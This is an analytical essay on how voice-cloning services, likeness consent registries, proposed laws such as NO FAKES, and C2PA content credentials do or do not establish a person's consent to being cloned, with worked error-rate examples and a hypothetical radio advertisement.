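In March 2025 the American nonprofit Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning products. Its investigators tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio with each product. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four of the companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning. At those four, investigators only had to tick a box or make a similar declaration, according to IT Brew (2025). Descript required a spoken consent statement, and Resemble AI also made unauthorized cloning harder, but Consumer Reports found weaknesses in both.

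The result agrees with an earlier investigation by the news outlet Proof, which the Joint Economic Committee letter cites. In 2024 Proof examined eight platforms and found that most made little or no attempt to confirm consent. But Consumer Reports' study was small, and Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the study relied partly on companies' own reports and that some companies didn't respond. The study also tested whether a barrier existed, not how often one works. A single successful clone is enough to show that a tick box doesn't stop an impostor, but it can't show what share of impostors a spoken statement stops.

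The services' procedures compare as follows, with the date of the evidence:

| Service | What the user had to do | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|
| PlayHT | Declare a right to clone the voice | March 2025 |
| Lovo | Declare a right to clone the voice | March 2025, before its bankruptcy |
| ElevenLabs | Declare a right to clone the voice; the company also cites other safeguards | March 2025 |
| Descript | Read and record a consent statement | March 2025 |
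| Resemble AI | Complete steps beyond a declaration | March 2025 |
| Speechify | Tick a box; a script appears, but the service does not check the words | July 2026 |

According to Biometric Update, ElevenLabs also screens customers, uses a "voice CAPTCHA" (a test meant to show that the speaker is present) and blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. The company may apply the CAPTCHA only to some kinds of clone, which would explain why Consumer Reports did not have to pass it. The block wouldn't help the actor in the furniture advertisement, who has a valuable voice but isn't well known.

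Speechify appears to have added its script since the 2025 test. For the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), law students at UCLA opened free and paid accounts and cloned the voices of a private person and a public figure who had not licensed their voice. They found that the service showed a script but accepted recordings of other words, and that opening an account required only an email address. The complaint is an advocacy group's case for regulators to act, and no regulator or court has ruled on it. But the finding is specific and easy for others to repeat. If it is correct, a log entry for a completed Speechify script step is not evidence that anyone consented.

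Pressure for stronger checks has come mostly from outside the companies. Consumer Reports recommended that services require a unique spoken consent statement (Axios, *AI voice-cloning scams*, 2025). Brookman took the findings to a Senate subcommittee that May and called for clearer rules on the responsibilities of tools and platforms (*Statement of Justin Brookman*, 2025). Hassan wrote to ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and the video company VEED. She asked ElevenLabs for figures that outsiders would need to tell whether a check works: how many attempts at unauthorized cloning it had detected, how many it caught only after the user had made the clone, and how often its block on public figures succeeds.

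### What a small error rate does at scale

Suppose a service receives one million cloning requests, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its check accepts 2% of the fraudulent requests and refuses 3% of the honest ones.

| | Requests | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 |
| Honest | 990,000 | 960,300 | 29,700 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 960,500 | 39,500 |

The check lets through 200 impostors and refuses 29,700 honest users. The share of accepted requests that are fraudulent falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,800. But about three-quarters of the people it refuses are honest, because honest users outnumber impostors 99 to 1. A refusal is therefore poor evidence of fraud, and a service that reported every refused user to the police would mostly report innocent people.

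Without legal liability or public error rates, a service has a financial reason to set a more lenient threshold for its check than the people it might harm would want. If each refused user would have paid $19 a month, the price of Speechify's cheapest plan with cloning, the service loses about $564,000 in monthly revenue. The 200 people whose voices the impostors copied are not its customers, and it doesn't bear most of their losses.

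An appeal process helps honest users but can undo much of the protection. Suppose every refused user appeals to a human reviewer, who accepts 90% of the honest users and 5% of the impostors. Only 2,970 honest users are still refused. But the reviewer also admits 490 impostors, bringing the total to 690, more than three times as many as before. Reviewers should therefore ask for different evidence, such as confirmation from the actor's union, instead of listening to the same recording again.

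Repeated attempts matter too. If an impostor has a 2% chance each time and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a chance of

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18%.

If all 10,000 impostors tried ten times each, about 1,800 would get through, assuming the attempts were independent. Real attempts probably aren't fully independent. A poor imitation will tend to fail repeatedly, but a determined impostor may also improve. A service should limit attempts per voice as well as per account, because opening another account may take only a new email address.

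## Looking up permission in a likeness registry

A service could also look a person up in the Human Consent Registry before cloning them. Since June 2026, people have been able to record there whether AI companies may use their name, face, voice or movements. The actor Cate Blanchett and three co-founders set up the registry through the nonprofit RSL Media, which has since renamed itself the Human Consent Foundation. The foundation's *Protect Human Creativity* explains that the new name avoids a misunderstanding, because "we are not a licensing organization".

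The registry uses the Human Consent Standard, a machine-readable format for stating these choices. It builds on Really Simple Licensing, which usually covers material at a particular web address. In *George Clooney, Tom Hanks, and Meryl Streep back new ‘Human Consent Standard’* (Roth, 2026), co-founder Eckart Walther explains that the new standard applies to the identity or work itself, "wherever it appears". The specification has been public since May 2026, although heise online's *Hollywood heavyweights support new rights standard for AI systems* reported then that it was not final.

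### Enrolling

The registry is free and open to people in the United States and the European Union. According to Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches ‘Human Consent Registry’ to Help Protect Your Likeness* (2026), the form has fields for a name, a profession, and a website or social media account. The person receives a Human Consent ID and picks one of three settings, colored like a traffic light:

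- **Allowed** (green) approves the use.
- **Allowed with terms** (yellow) approves it only on conditions, such as permission, credit, payment or limits.
- **Prohibited** (red) refuses it.

The registry opened with identity only. Its operators planned to add creative works, fictional characters, and marks such as logos.

People must verify their identity when they enroll, but the launch announcement does not describe the evidence required. Control of a social media account shows that the registrant posts there, which may be enough for a famous actor. But a little-known voice actor may have no recognizable account, and an impostor could open one in the actor's name. The director Steven Soderbergh, a supporter, has called the system "resistant to manipulation", but that will be true only if the identity check is good.

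Agents, managers, unions and licensing organizations can also act for people. RSL Media's *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026) mentions an "approved pathway" for represented people but doesn't explain how the registry confirms a representative's authority. Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026), a law firm's analysis, advises representatives to add contract terms that permit and require them to keep clients' entries accurate. That would help, but an agency that enters hundreds of clients at once could make the kind of bulk error that publishers made in the Anthropic settlement. An entry may also become outdated if an actor changes agents and nobody updates it. A useful entry would therefore show who made it and when.

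### Whether AI companies will consult it

Walther describes a two-step lookup in which a crawler finds a declaration through a website's robots.txt file, then checks it against the registry. This could work for the street-market photograph if the woman had enrolled and the photographer's site pointed to her entry, but the site has no obvious reason to link to it. The method doesn't suit a voice-cloning service, because a customer uploads a sound file and no website is involved. The service would have to search the registry itself.

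An AI company has no obligation to search the registry. AFP's launch report, published by eNCA as *Hollywood powerhouses bring AI fight to Europe*, says RSL Media hopes AI companies will consult it voluntarily. The Foundation's home page lists twelve supporters, none of them an AI developer: ten film-industry figures, the Creative Artists Agency (CAA) and the Music Artists Coalition. Scott Mann, who runs the AI film company Flawless, praised the registry in the launch announcement but did not promise to query it. The home page also gives no enrollment figure, so an outsider can't judge how likely a search is to find anyone.

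At the launch, some technology-industry representatives worried that projects like this could put European companies at a disadvantage. *Consenting adults* (Montero Lopez, 2026) quotes Soderbergh's reply that the registry is "not a law" or a restriction but a "persuasive mechanism". That answers the worry about competition, but it also means that companies acting in bad faith can ignore the registry, which is its main weakness. Venable expects responsible companies to query it to protect their reputations. The first to do so will probably be those that already ask for consent, so the early benefit to people like Paul Lehrman may be small.

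In *Cate Blanchett launches AI ‘consent’ tool in Parliament*, Henning reports Blanchett's more modest argument that "every standard starts somewhere" and that regulators could later use the entries as evidence. In *Actor Blanchett urges use of consent registry in EU*, Newman (2026) reports that the registry would produce timestamped records of both consent and later uses. Consent records are easy to produce. If an actor chose red on 1 February, a company that cloned the actor's voice in March would struggle to argue that nobody had objected publicly. Records of later uses are harder to produce, because the registry can log a use only if the company reports it or at least queries the registry first.

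### Searching for the actor by name

Suppose the actor in the furniture advertisement is called David Jones, and the cloning service checks the registry. If he has given the service his Human Consent ID, the service can go straight to his entry. It should still confirm that the ID is his, for example by messaging the contact listed in the entry, since anyone could copy the ID of someone who chose green.

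Without an ID, the service has to search by name. If half a million people have enrolled and one in 5,000 is called David Jones, the search returns 100 entries. The profession field might narrow these to two or three voice actors, and their websites might show which one is the right man. If the service stops at the first green entry, it may have permission from the wrong David Jones. If it relies on a red entry that belongs to someone else, the actor loses a job.

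The advertising agency has a worse problem, because it may know only the voice's product name. A subscriber who looked up "Kyle Snow" would have learned nothing about Lehrman, and might have found an unrelated person with that name. The agency would first have to get the actor's name from the cloning service, whose rights it is trying to check.

### Searching by voice

A voice search would not need a name. Software would compare the voice in the advertisement with a stored sample from everyone in the registry. The enrollment form Gizmodo describes collects no voice recordings or face scans, so a voice search would require a new biometric database, which stores measurements of people's bodies or voices that can identify them.

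A registry search would also make far more comparisons than a cloning service's consent check, which compares only two recordings. Suppose the software wrongly matches different speakers once in 100,000 comparisons, which is an excellent rate for a single comparison. Each search of a registry of one million voices would still produce about ten false matches.

Suppose the operator tightens the threshold until false matches occur only once in 10 million comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, a search for someone who has not enrolled still has a

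1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

chance of returning at least one stranger. How much this matters depends on how many of the voices that services look up are in the registry. If 2% are, and the software finds 95% of those, 10,000 searches would give roughly these results:

| Voices searched | Number | Searches that return a match |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 200 | 190 correct |
| Not enrolled | 9,800 | About 930 false |

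Only about one match in six would be correct. A match could be a useful reason to contact someone, but a service should not treat it as that person's permission or refusal. The search is even harder when people sound alike, or when a service blends several actors into one cloned voice that matches none of them closely.

### What each answer means

| Result | What it supports | What the cloning service should do |
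|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Someone enrolled as David Jones gave a general permission | Confirm that he is the actor, save a dated copy, and get an agreement for this job |
| Allowed with terms | He may agree on conditions | Contact him and negotiate |
| Prohibited | He has refused in general | Stop, unless he confirms a separate agreement |
| Not found | Very little | Ask the actor |

An actor may be missing from the registry because he has never heard of it, lives outside the two regions it serves, enrolled under a stage name or dislikes giving out personal data. A blank result from a small registry is therefore weak evidence that the actor would agree to be cloned. Suppose 600 of 1,000 voice actors would refuse to let a service clone them, and only 20 people, all from those 600, have enrolled. A search that finds nothing lowers the chance that the actor would refuse from 60% to 580/980,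 or about 59%.

Reading a blank result as a refusal would be equally wrong. Linnea Sage could have signed a valid cloning contract without registering it. If services refused everyone they could not find, they would make a voluntary registry a requirement for working.

A green entry leaves most of the consent record for the furniture advertisement blank, including the recordings, the shop, the territory, the dates and the fee. RSL Media's *About RSL*, from an early version of the nonprofit's site, stated that the standard "does not negotiate, license, or administer rights". So if the agency claims to have paid the actor $2,000 for a three-month campaign, his general permission doesn't prove that this agreement exists or replace it. He may also have promised one company exclusive use of his voice, which a green setting would not reveal. It is an open question whether the entry could serve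 as the written consent that New York requires for advertising, but it would at least have to come from him and clearly cover that use.

A red entry doesn't disprove a contract either. An actor might refuse strangers in general but work happily with one studio. He might also choose red because he regrets an agreement he has already signed, and its terms determine whether he can withdraw. In both cases, the service has to talk to him.

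Venable also warns that companies that control distribution could make broad AI permission a condition of work. A green or yellow setting would then be authentic, and the actor would have chosen it, but a later user could not tell from the color how much choice the actor had.

### Likeness detection and commercial registries

YouTube's likeness detection helps creators find videos that may show their face, rather than letting others look up whether they have permission to use it. YouTube began opening it in October 2025 to creators in its ad revenue-sharing program. A creator supplies an identity document and a short selfie video, and software looks for the creator's face in other people's uploads. The creator reviews the possible matches and can ask YouTube to remove a video.

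This arrangement handles false matches better because the creator can see at once that a video shows somebody else. YouTube warned early users that the results might include genuine footage of them, which they can also recognize. But the software matches faces and has no information about contracts, and an advertisement that the creator licensed could look exactly like one that a stranger made.

Detection also begins only after someone has uploaded the video, and it covers only one platform. At launch the tool scanned for faces, so it would have missed Lehrman's voice on a podcast, and it can't monitor radio. Its great advantage over the Human Consent Registry is that it works without the cooperation of whoever made the clone.

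A commercial licensing registry can come closer to proving that a particular agreement exists. CAA, for instance, stores scans of clients' faces and bodies and recordings of their voices in its CAA Vault. A company that controls the source files and arranges the deals can record who received which file, for what purpose and until when. A checker given a license number from such a company could ask it whether the license was real and still in force.

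These records cover only the company's clients and the deals it knows about. An actor could have licensed the same voice elsewhere years earlier. A company that earns a fee from each license also has some reason to approve licenses quickly. The Art Loss Register shows that this kind of conflict of interest is hard to avoid in a business that serves both sides. Outsiders may also be unable to see the entries, since actors and advertisers usually want to keep their prices private.

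| System | What a checker starts with | What it can find | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Consent Registry | A name or ID | A general permission or refusal | No particular contract, and few may have enrolled |
| YouTube likeness detection | The face of an enrolled creator | Uploaded videos that may show it | Authorization, and anything off YouTube |
| Commercial registry | A client or license number | A specific license, if the company arranged it | People and deals outside the company |

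Some performers have turned to trademark law, which already has an official register. Roth reports that Matthew McConaughey trademarked clips of himself, and that Taylor Swift applied to register a photograph and two short recordings of her introducing herself. A trademark registration has legal effect. But trademarks protect signs that customers use to identify a product's source, so a registered phrase may do little against a clone that says something else.

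### The privacy objection

People must give personal information to another organization before they can tell AI companies to leave them alone. Gizmodo raises this objection and advises anyone enrolling to be wary. The added risk seems modest for an actor whose name, profession and website are already public. The woman at the street market might give up more, because she may have no public profile and the entry would create one.

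The objection becomes much stronger for a registry that people can search by face or voice. People can replace a stolen password, but they can't easily change their face. The search would also affect people who never enrolled. To find out which people in a million photographs had refused, a developer would have to run face recognition on everyone in them, including the woman, who might mind that more than the training.

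Supporters can reply that enrollment is voluntary. They can also argue that famous people already face unauthorized clones made from public recordings, so one more protected copy adds little danger. A registry could also restrict searches to approved companies, return only a yes or no, and delete the submitted sample afterwards. These measures would limit the damage from misuse, but an approved company could still submit a stranger's photograph to learn whether that person is enrolled.

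The law would also limit such a database. Illinois requires a company to get written consent before it collects someone's voiceprint or face scan, and EU law restricts the use of biometric data to identify people. A registry could get consent from its own members fairly easily, but a company searching it would have more trouble because it doesn't yet know whose face or voice it has.

For the furniture advertisement, the cloning service can more simply ask the actor for his ID and compare his voice only with the sample for that entry. This needs one comparison instead of a million, and leaves people who have no part in the job out of the search.

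### The NO FAKES bill

The NO FAKES bill would create a federal right over clones, which state laws mostly govern now. Venable reports that a bipartisan group reintroduced the bill in April 2025 and revised it in May 2026, and that Congress had not passed it as of June. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The details below come from the April 2025 text and may have changed in the revision.

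That text would give each person, famous or not, the right to authorize highly realistic computer-generated replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A living person could license the right for up to ten years, in a signed document with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. A green entry in the Human Consent Registry would probably be too general to meet that standard. After the person's death, the right would pass to their heirs for ten years. The heirs could extend it, up to 70 years after the death, by showing that they were still using it and filing a notice with the U.S. Copyright Office. Under the bill, the office would keep a public directory, which would be an official likeness register but would mostly cover people who have died.

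People who publish or distribute an unauthorized replica could be liable if they know it is unauthorized or deliberately avoid finding out. Companies could also be liable if they offer tools designed primarily to make unauthorized replicas of particular people. A service that clones any voice a customer uploads would have a good argument that its tool doesn't fit that description. There are exceptions for news reporting, documentaries, commentary, satire and parody.

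Platforms that followed a takedown procedure would be protected from liability. Suppose the furniture shop posts its advertisement on a video site. If the actor sent a notice identifying it, the site would have to remove it as soon as is technically and practically feasible. The site would also use digital fingerprints to find and remove other copies. But the shop could use the same clone to record a new script, and the actor might need to send another notice.

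Damages would start at $5,000 per work for an individual and could reach $750,000 per work for an online service that had made no good-faith effort to comply. A person could claim actual losses instead if they were higher. Even the lowest figure is substantial for a freelancer who was paid $400, although a lawsuit could easily cost more than $5,000.

### Denmark's proposal

The Danish government proposed a similar right in 2025 as an amendment to copyright law. Anyone publishing a realistic digital imitation of a person's face, voice or other personal characteristics would need that person's consent. Protection would last until 50 years after the person's death, and there would be exceptions for satire and parody. The proposal provided for removal and ordinary compensation, but not fixed sums like those in the American bill. In June 2026 Henning described Denmark as still moving towards these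 protections, with Cyprus following, and noted that neither initiative applies across the EU.

Putting the right in copyright law is somewhat odd, because copyright protects creative works and a person's face isn't one. But it may help in practice, since platforms already have procedures for copyright complaints. It also makes it easy to explain to someone who finds a clone of their voice online that the publisher needs either their consent or an exception.

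### A duty to check before generating

Neither proposal would require a cloning service to search a registry before generating speech. Both mainly concern what people publish, and platforms' duties begin when someone complains. A clone that someone makes and keeps private would usually fall outside both proposals.

They could still encourage checks. Venable suggests that under NO FAKES, a company's failure to query the registry or honor an entry might count as evidence that it knowingly disregarded people's rights. That argument seems persuasive against a company that found a red entry and went ahead, but weaker against one that never looked. That company could claim it knew nothing, and the actor would have to show that it avoided the registry on purpose. Without a clear duty to search, some companies might decide that searching creates more legal risk than it removes.

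Lawmakers could fix this by making the search compulsory. But while few people have enrolled, a service would search for David Jones, find nothing, and save the blank result as proof that it took care, much as the National Gallery of Australia kept a clean certificate for a stolen bronze. A better rule would require the service to get consent from the person whose voice it is cloning, and also to search the registry in case someone has impersonated that person.

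## What content credentials prove about a file

A registry search leaves no trace in the advertisement, so a radio station that receives only the finished audio file can't tell whether anyone ran one. A content credential, which can be stored inside the file, is a signed record of how the file was made and changed. Its format is set by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body. C2PA published version 2.3 of its specification, *Content Credentials*, in December 2025.

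### How software builds a credential

Suppose the voice-cloning service adds a credential to the furniture advertisement. Its software works in this order:

1. It writes assertions, which are single statements about the file. One records that AI software created the audio, and another holds a hash of the audio.
2. It calculates a hash of each assertion and lists these hashes in a claim, along with the software's own name.
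3. It signs the claim with a private key that only the service should have, and attaches a certificate identifying the service as the key's owner.
4. If possible, it gets a time stamp from an independent authority.
5. It places the whole record in the audio file.

A hash is a short value that software calculates from data, and almost any change to the data gives a completely different value. With SHA-256, one of the methods C2PA allows, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

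If the agency changes the creation date in an assertion, the assertion no longer matches its hash in the claim. If the agency updates that hash too, the signature fails, and the agency can't sign again as the service without the service's key. But it can discard the whole record and sign a new one with its own certificate. A checker would then see the agency's name instead of the service's.

A simplified claim for the advertisement might look like this:

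```
claim_generator_info:  Example Voice Studio 4.1
created_assertions:
    c2pa.actions.v2             hash: 7kQe...
    c2pa.hash.data              hash: U9Gy...
gathered_assertions:
    com.example.voice-consent   hash: b2Xd...
signature:             c2pa.signature
```

The difference between "created" and "gathered" assertions matters for consent. C2PA attributes created assertions to the signer. Gathered assertions come from elsewhere, such as a form that a customer filled in, and the signer does not vouch for them. If a customer ticks a box declaring a right to use David Jones's voice, the service should list that declaration as a gathered assertion. The signature would then show that the declaration was in the record when the service signed it, but not that it was true.

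### Hard and soft bindings

The hash of the audio is a hard binding, which ties the credential to one exact file. Because the credential is part of that file, the software has to leave it out of the hash calculation. The software may also leave out ordinary metadata, in which case a checking tool reports the extra exclusion. Even when the hash covers ordinary metadata, the signer isn't responsible for the metadata's content. If the street-market photograph has an open license in an ordinary metadata field, a valid credential shows at most that nobody has changed the field since signing.

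A hard binding breaks easily. If the radio station converts the advertisement to a smaller audio format, the hash no longer matches, although the advertisement sounds the same. A soft binding, which is either an inaudible watermark in the recording or a digital fingerprint calculated from the sound, can survive the conversion. Software can use it to search an online repository for a stored copy of the credential. Somebody who records the broadcast at home gets no metadata, so a soft binding would be the only way to find the credential.

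However, a soft binding may also match an altered file. If someone changes the price of a sofa in a recording from $499 to $49, the rest of the recording could still lead to the original credential. The specification therefore forbids using a soft binding in place of a hard one. In its assessment of possible harms, C2PA (2024) also recommends that a person check each match.

### Time stamps, trust lists and conformance

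Signing certificates expire, often long before anyone disputes a file. Suppose the service signs the advertisement on 20 February 2026 with a certificate that expires in December. The credential stops being valid in December unless it has a time stamp, which lets a checker in 2029 confirm that the signature existed while the certificate was still valid. The time stamp gives only a latest possible date for the signature. It doesn't show when the actor recorded the original samples, or whether he had agreed to anything by then.

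Time stamps also limit the damage from a stolen key. If the issuer revokes the service's certificate, signatures time-stamped after the revocation date fail, while earlier ones remain valid. But if a thief takes the key in April and the revocation dates from June, anything the thief signs in between will still look valid.

Anyone can make a certificate, so a checking tool also traces it back to an issuer on a trust list. C2PA's list covers issuers of certificates for hardware and software. Tools must include it for certificates made specifically for C2PA signing, but they can add other lists, and users can keep a private list of signers they know. Two correctly working tools can therefore reach different results about whether to trust the same file.

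C2PA also runs a conformance program for certificate issuers and for products that create or check credentials. According to C2PA (2025), participants sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that they meet the requirements, and products that pass go on a public list. The certificate records a security level for how well the product protects things like its signing key. Digital Double Technologies' *Formal Comment* (2026) reports that in February 2026 SSL.com became the first publicly trusted issuer to offer production-ready certificates under the program.

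The program is useful because a badly made product could sign almost anything. But it covers the product and not its customers' contracts, so a listed voice-cloning service could still generate speech from recordings it had no right to use.

Some researchers doubt that the technical part is ready either. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, 2026) calls C2PA promising but advises against relying on it yet for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. If Jones sued over the advertisement, his lawyers would be wise to ask for the service's logs as well as the credential.

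### The furniture advertisement passes every check

Suppose the agency's employee had no agreement with Jones. The employee uploaded an episode of his podcast to the cloning service, ticked the box and typed the script. The radio station then validates the finished file:

| Check | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Audio against its hash | Match | Nobody has changed the audio since signing |
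| Assertions against the claim | Match | Nobody has changed the statements |
| Signature | Valid | Someone with the service's key signed the claim |
| Certificate | On the trust list and not revoked | An accepted issuer gave it to the service |
| Time stamp | Trusted | The signature existed by 20 February |

The statements the service vouches for are also true. Its software did use AI to create this audio. The only false statement is the employee's declaration, which the service passed on without vouching for it. A station that treated the passing result as proof of a license would broadcast an unauthorized clone.

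C2PA writes in its answers to common questions that content credentials show only whether provenance information is well formed, free from tampering and signed by someone on a known trust list, not whether it is "true".

The credential could contain more about the source recordings. C2PA calls earlier files "ingredients" and has three kinds: a parent that somebody edited, a component that somebody inserted, and an input that helped to make the new file, such as a prompt. The service could list the podcast episode as an input. But the new file still passes the check if an ingredient has no credential of its own. The checking tool only notes that the ingredient's provenance is unknown, and it omits that note for inputs.

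A properly signed studio recording, listed as an ingredient, would be better evidence. The station could check the studio's signature, but it couldn't compare the recording with its hash, because the recording isn't in the advertisement. It would have to trust that the service made that comparison, as the specification requires when software adds an ingredient.

A credential would still have helped Paul Lehrman. If Lovo had signed its output and the podcast had kept the credential, he could have seen at once whose software had produced the voice. Lovo would also have found it hard to deny making that recording. In terms of the six links, a credential is good evidence that the file is the one described, and it can help show how somebody made it. It provides little evidence of whether the actor agreed or within what limits.

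Similarly, if the street-market photographer's camera signed the picture when she took it, the credential would be much better evidence of its origin than the name in a dataset's index. But the camera can't record whether she later sold the copyright. C2PA states that its specifications "do not legally establish ownership", and accepts that false ownership claims could appear, for example on old pictures that never had a credential. A stranger could add a correctly signed credential to a photograph from 1998, much as Drewe placed a new catalogue on an old library's shelves. The time stamp might expose the false claim, since the original photographer would not be expected to first sign the picture in 2026.

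### Naming the creator

Early versions of the specification let credentials include people's identities. Version 2.0, from January 2024, removed identified humans from the information about assertions. It also removed the "Training & Data Mining" assertion, which creators could use to refuse AI training. C2PA attributes these removals to a "philosophical change". "Actor" would no longer mean people and organizations, and the new default trust list would cover hardware and software.

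The change makes practical sense because an issuer can examine a camera and certify that it signs pictures securely, but can't tell from the camera who is holding it or whether that person owns the rights they want to reserve. The change also helped privacy, since C2PA notes that from version 2.0 the assertions it controls can't include explicit personal information.

The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), which also took on the training assertion, fills the gap with its separate *Identity Assertion*. This lets a "named actor", meaning any named person or organization, document their relationship to a file independently of the software that signed the main claim. A photographer could use it to connect her name to the street-market picture, and a checker could verify that connection separately from the camera's signature.

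The name in a credential is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Building AI Trust at Scale* explains that creators have no single identifier that anyone can look up, so CAWG accepts several kinds, including social media accounts and ISNI, a numbering system for contributors to creative works. A social media account proves only that someone controls the account, not who they are, and likeness registries have the same weakness.

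The assertion concerns whoever made the file, which in the furniture advertisement would normally be the agency. A verified agency name would help Jones find out whom to sue, but it would not show that he had agreed. According to Digital Double Technologies, version 1.2 of the assertion, which CAWG ratified in December 2025, covers only creators, not the consent of the people depicted.

Jones could perhaps use the assertion himself. If he listened to the finished advertisement and then signed it as its performer, the station would have good evidence that he knew about this exact recording, which a general green setting in a registry would not show. But the signature alone would not specify the territory, end date or fee, and no actor could sign every clip from a service that generates thousands a day.

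### Consent of the person depicted

Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification has standard assertions for things such as editing actions, thumbnails, hashes, ingredients and time stamps, but none for the consent of a person whose face or voice appears in a file. C2PA's harms assessment discusses consent to gather and share information, but only the creator's consent, so that guidance doesn't cover someone who appears in a photograph but didn't create it.

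A company can invent an assertion of its own, like the `com.example.voice-consent` entry in the claim above. Two of the specification's rules limit its value as evidence:

- A checking tool confirms that nobody has altered a custom assertion but doesn't have to interpret it. Text reading "consent refused" would pass just as easily as "consent given".
- Later users can remove the assertion when they turn the file into an ingredient of something new. They have to declare the removal, and the assertion's label stays visible, so a checker would at least learn that a consent statement had once existed. The rules forbid removing hard bindings or the list of editing actions.

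Several proposals would go further. One would create a standard C2PA assertion for digital likenesses, so that every tool could recognize a consent statement. Another, discussed within CAWG, would expand its training assertion into a set of short permission flags, each linked to a registry that holds the full terms. Software can read flags easily, but they would omit much of what an actor's contract contains. The flag "Advertising: allowed" would fit both Jones's agreement for one furniture shop and an agreement covering every product, so a checker would need to follow the link to tell them apart.

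Digital Double Technologies submitted a third proposal to CAWG in March 2026, for a separate service that checkers can query to find out whether the person depicted currently authorizes a use. The company's comment complains that production systems are already signing performer scans and on-set footage with no field for consent. C2PA's own list of standard assertions supports the point about the missing field. However, the company was promoting its own design, including a "Consent Receipt Object" and an "Identity Permission State", and would presumably benefit if others adopted it. Its comment asked for a presentation slot and further discussion, so CAWG had not accepted the design at that point.

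### When the actor withdraws consent

A consent assertion inside a file records what somebody stated when the service signed the file, and it can't change afterwards without breaking the signature. A live lookup gives the current status of the consent. Suppose Jones did agree to the advertisement, for broadcast from 1 March to 31 May, and can withdraw on 14 days' notice. He gives notice on 3 April. Once the notice period ends, the file still records his consent, but a live lookup shows that he has withdrawn it.

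| Who is checking, and when | Signed snapshot | Live lookup |
|---|---|---|
| The station, 1 March | Allowed | Allowed |
| The station, 10 April | Allowed | Allowed until 17 April |
| The station, 20 April | Allowed | Withdrawn |
| A court in 2028, about a broadcast on 10 March | Allowed when signed | Withdrawn, unless the service keeps past answers |

The snapshot is wrong on 20 April, and a station relying on it would keep broadcasting for six weeks. In 2028 the live lookup could mislead instead, by making a lawful broadcast look unauthorized. The station should keep both the signed terms and a dated, signed copy of each lookup result. The lookup service would also have to keep a history, or nobody could use it to check past dates.

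Digital Double Technologies compares its proposal to the online checks that software makes for revoked certificates. The technology is comparable, but a consent check has to use the date of the broadcast rather than the date of the signature. When an issuer revokes a certificate, signatures with an earlier valid time stamp are still accepted. Under that rule, an advertisement signed in February would stay "allowed" even if Jones withdrew consent in April.

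The certificate system offers a good model for saving the results of status checks. When software signs a file, it can collect the certificate's status and store the dated response in the credential, where others can read it later without going online. The agency could likewise attach the result of a new consent check to each week's delivery to the station. If each result were valid for seven days, a withdrawal could take up to a week to reach the station. That delay would be acceptable under a 14-day notice period, but not if a clone were causing immediate harm.

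The lookup service may also fail to respond. If it is available 99.9% of the time, about 1,000 of every million evenly spread requests will get no reply. Under C2PA's rules, when a certificate check gets no reply, the tool records this, and the credential can still pass. That seems too lenient for a first broadcast, where a station could wait an hour and try again. It might be reasonable for a repeat if the previous day's check had passed. The service could also shut down, as Lovo did, so someone would need to be responsible for preserving its records.

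Version 2.3 introduced an assertion that can hold a link to such a service. It points to an outside web address without a hash, so the content there can change. But the assertion has to go in the gathered list, so the signer doesn't vouch for it, and ordinary validation doesn't open the link. Without a further standard, a station's software could display a perfect result and never check whether Jones had withdrawn.

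A lookup also can't show that the original agreement was genuine, so the service, like a likeness registry, would need good identity checks for both agreements and withdrawals. A false withdrawal could take a lawful advertisement off the air.

### When a credential disappears

All of this assumes the credential is still there. C2PA's implementation guidance recommends against removing a credential completely unless the software leaves a link to a copy stored elsewhere. The guidance also notes that many publishers, including The New York Times, have stripped metadata from images. It cites a 2019 review, which predates C2PA, so the review shows an old publishing habit rather than a decision to reject credentials.

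Suppose the photographer uploads her signed street-market picture to a photo-sharing site, which makes it smaller. The site has three main choices:

- It can drop the credential. Anyone who downloads the picture then finds nothing to check.
- It can copy the old credential into the new file. The hash fails, and the picture looks as if somebody has tampered with it.
- It can sign a new credential that lists the original as the parent and records the resizing. A checker can then see both signatures, but has to trust the site's software to have compared the original with its hash.

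Only the third choice preserves the history, and it requires the site to obtain a certificate and run signing software. A fair test of a platform is therefore to upload a signed file, download it again and run a validator on the downloaded copy. An on-screen label isn't enough, because the platform could display one and still give users a file without a credential.

A missing credential is weak evidence of wrongdoing. C2PA is voluntary, most existing files never had a credential, and an honest photographer can lose one by uploading a picture to a site that strips metadata. People who clone voices without permission also have a reason to remove credentials. A watermark may survive the removal, but it only leads back to a credential if someone stored a copy of that credential in a repository the checker can search.

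### Privacy

Credentials that stay attached to a file may reveal more than its creator intended. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a World Privacy Forum report (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), warns that companies that build C2PA products could override C2PA's privacy guidance. A standards body can recommend that an app ask before adding a location or a name, but the app's maker decides whether the app asks.

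C2PA's general position, set out before that report, is that using credentials is optional, that its process requires no sensitive information, and that creators should be able to see what a credential will contain before the software signs it. These protections are reasonable for a photographer who chooses her own tools, but they would help less if an employer or a large platform made credentials compulsory. C2PA's own list of possible harms includes AI tools that require users to sign in and then put their personal details in credentials, and governments that use the system to force journalists to identify themselves.

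Removing information from a credential later may not keep it private. If a repository still holds an earlier version that contains the removed details, a soft binding can lead to it. Live lookups could also reveal who is checking which file, which is why C2PA makes online certificate checks optional.

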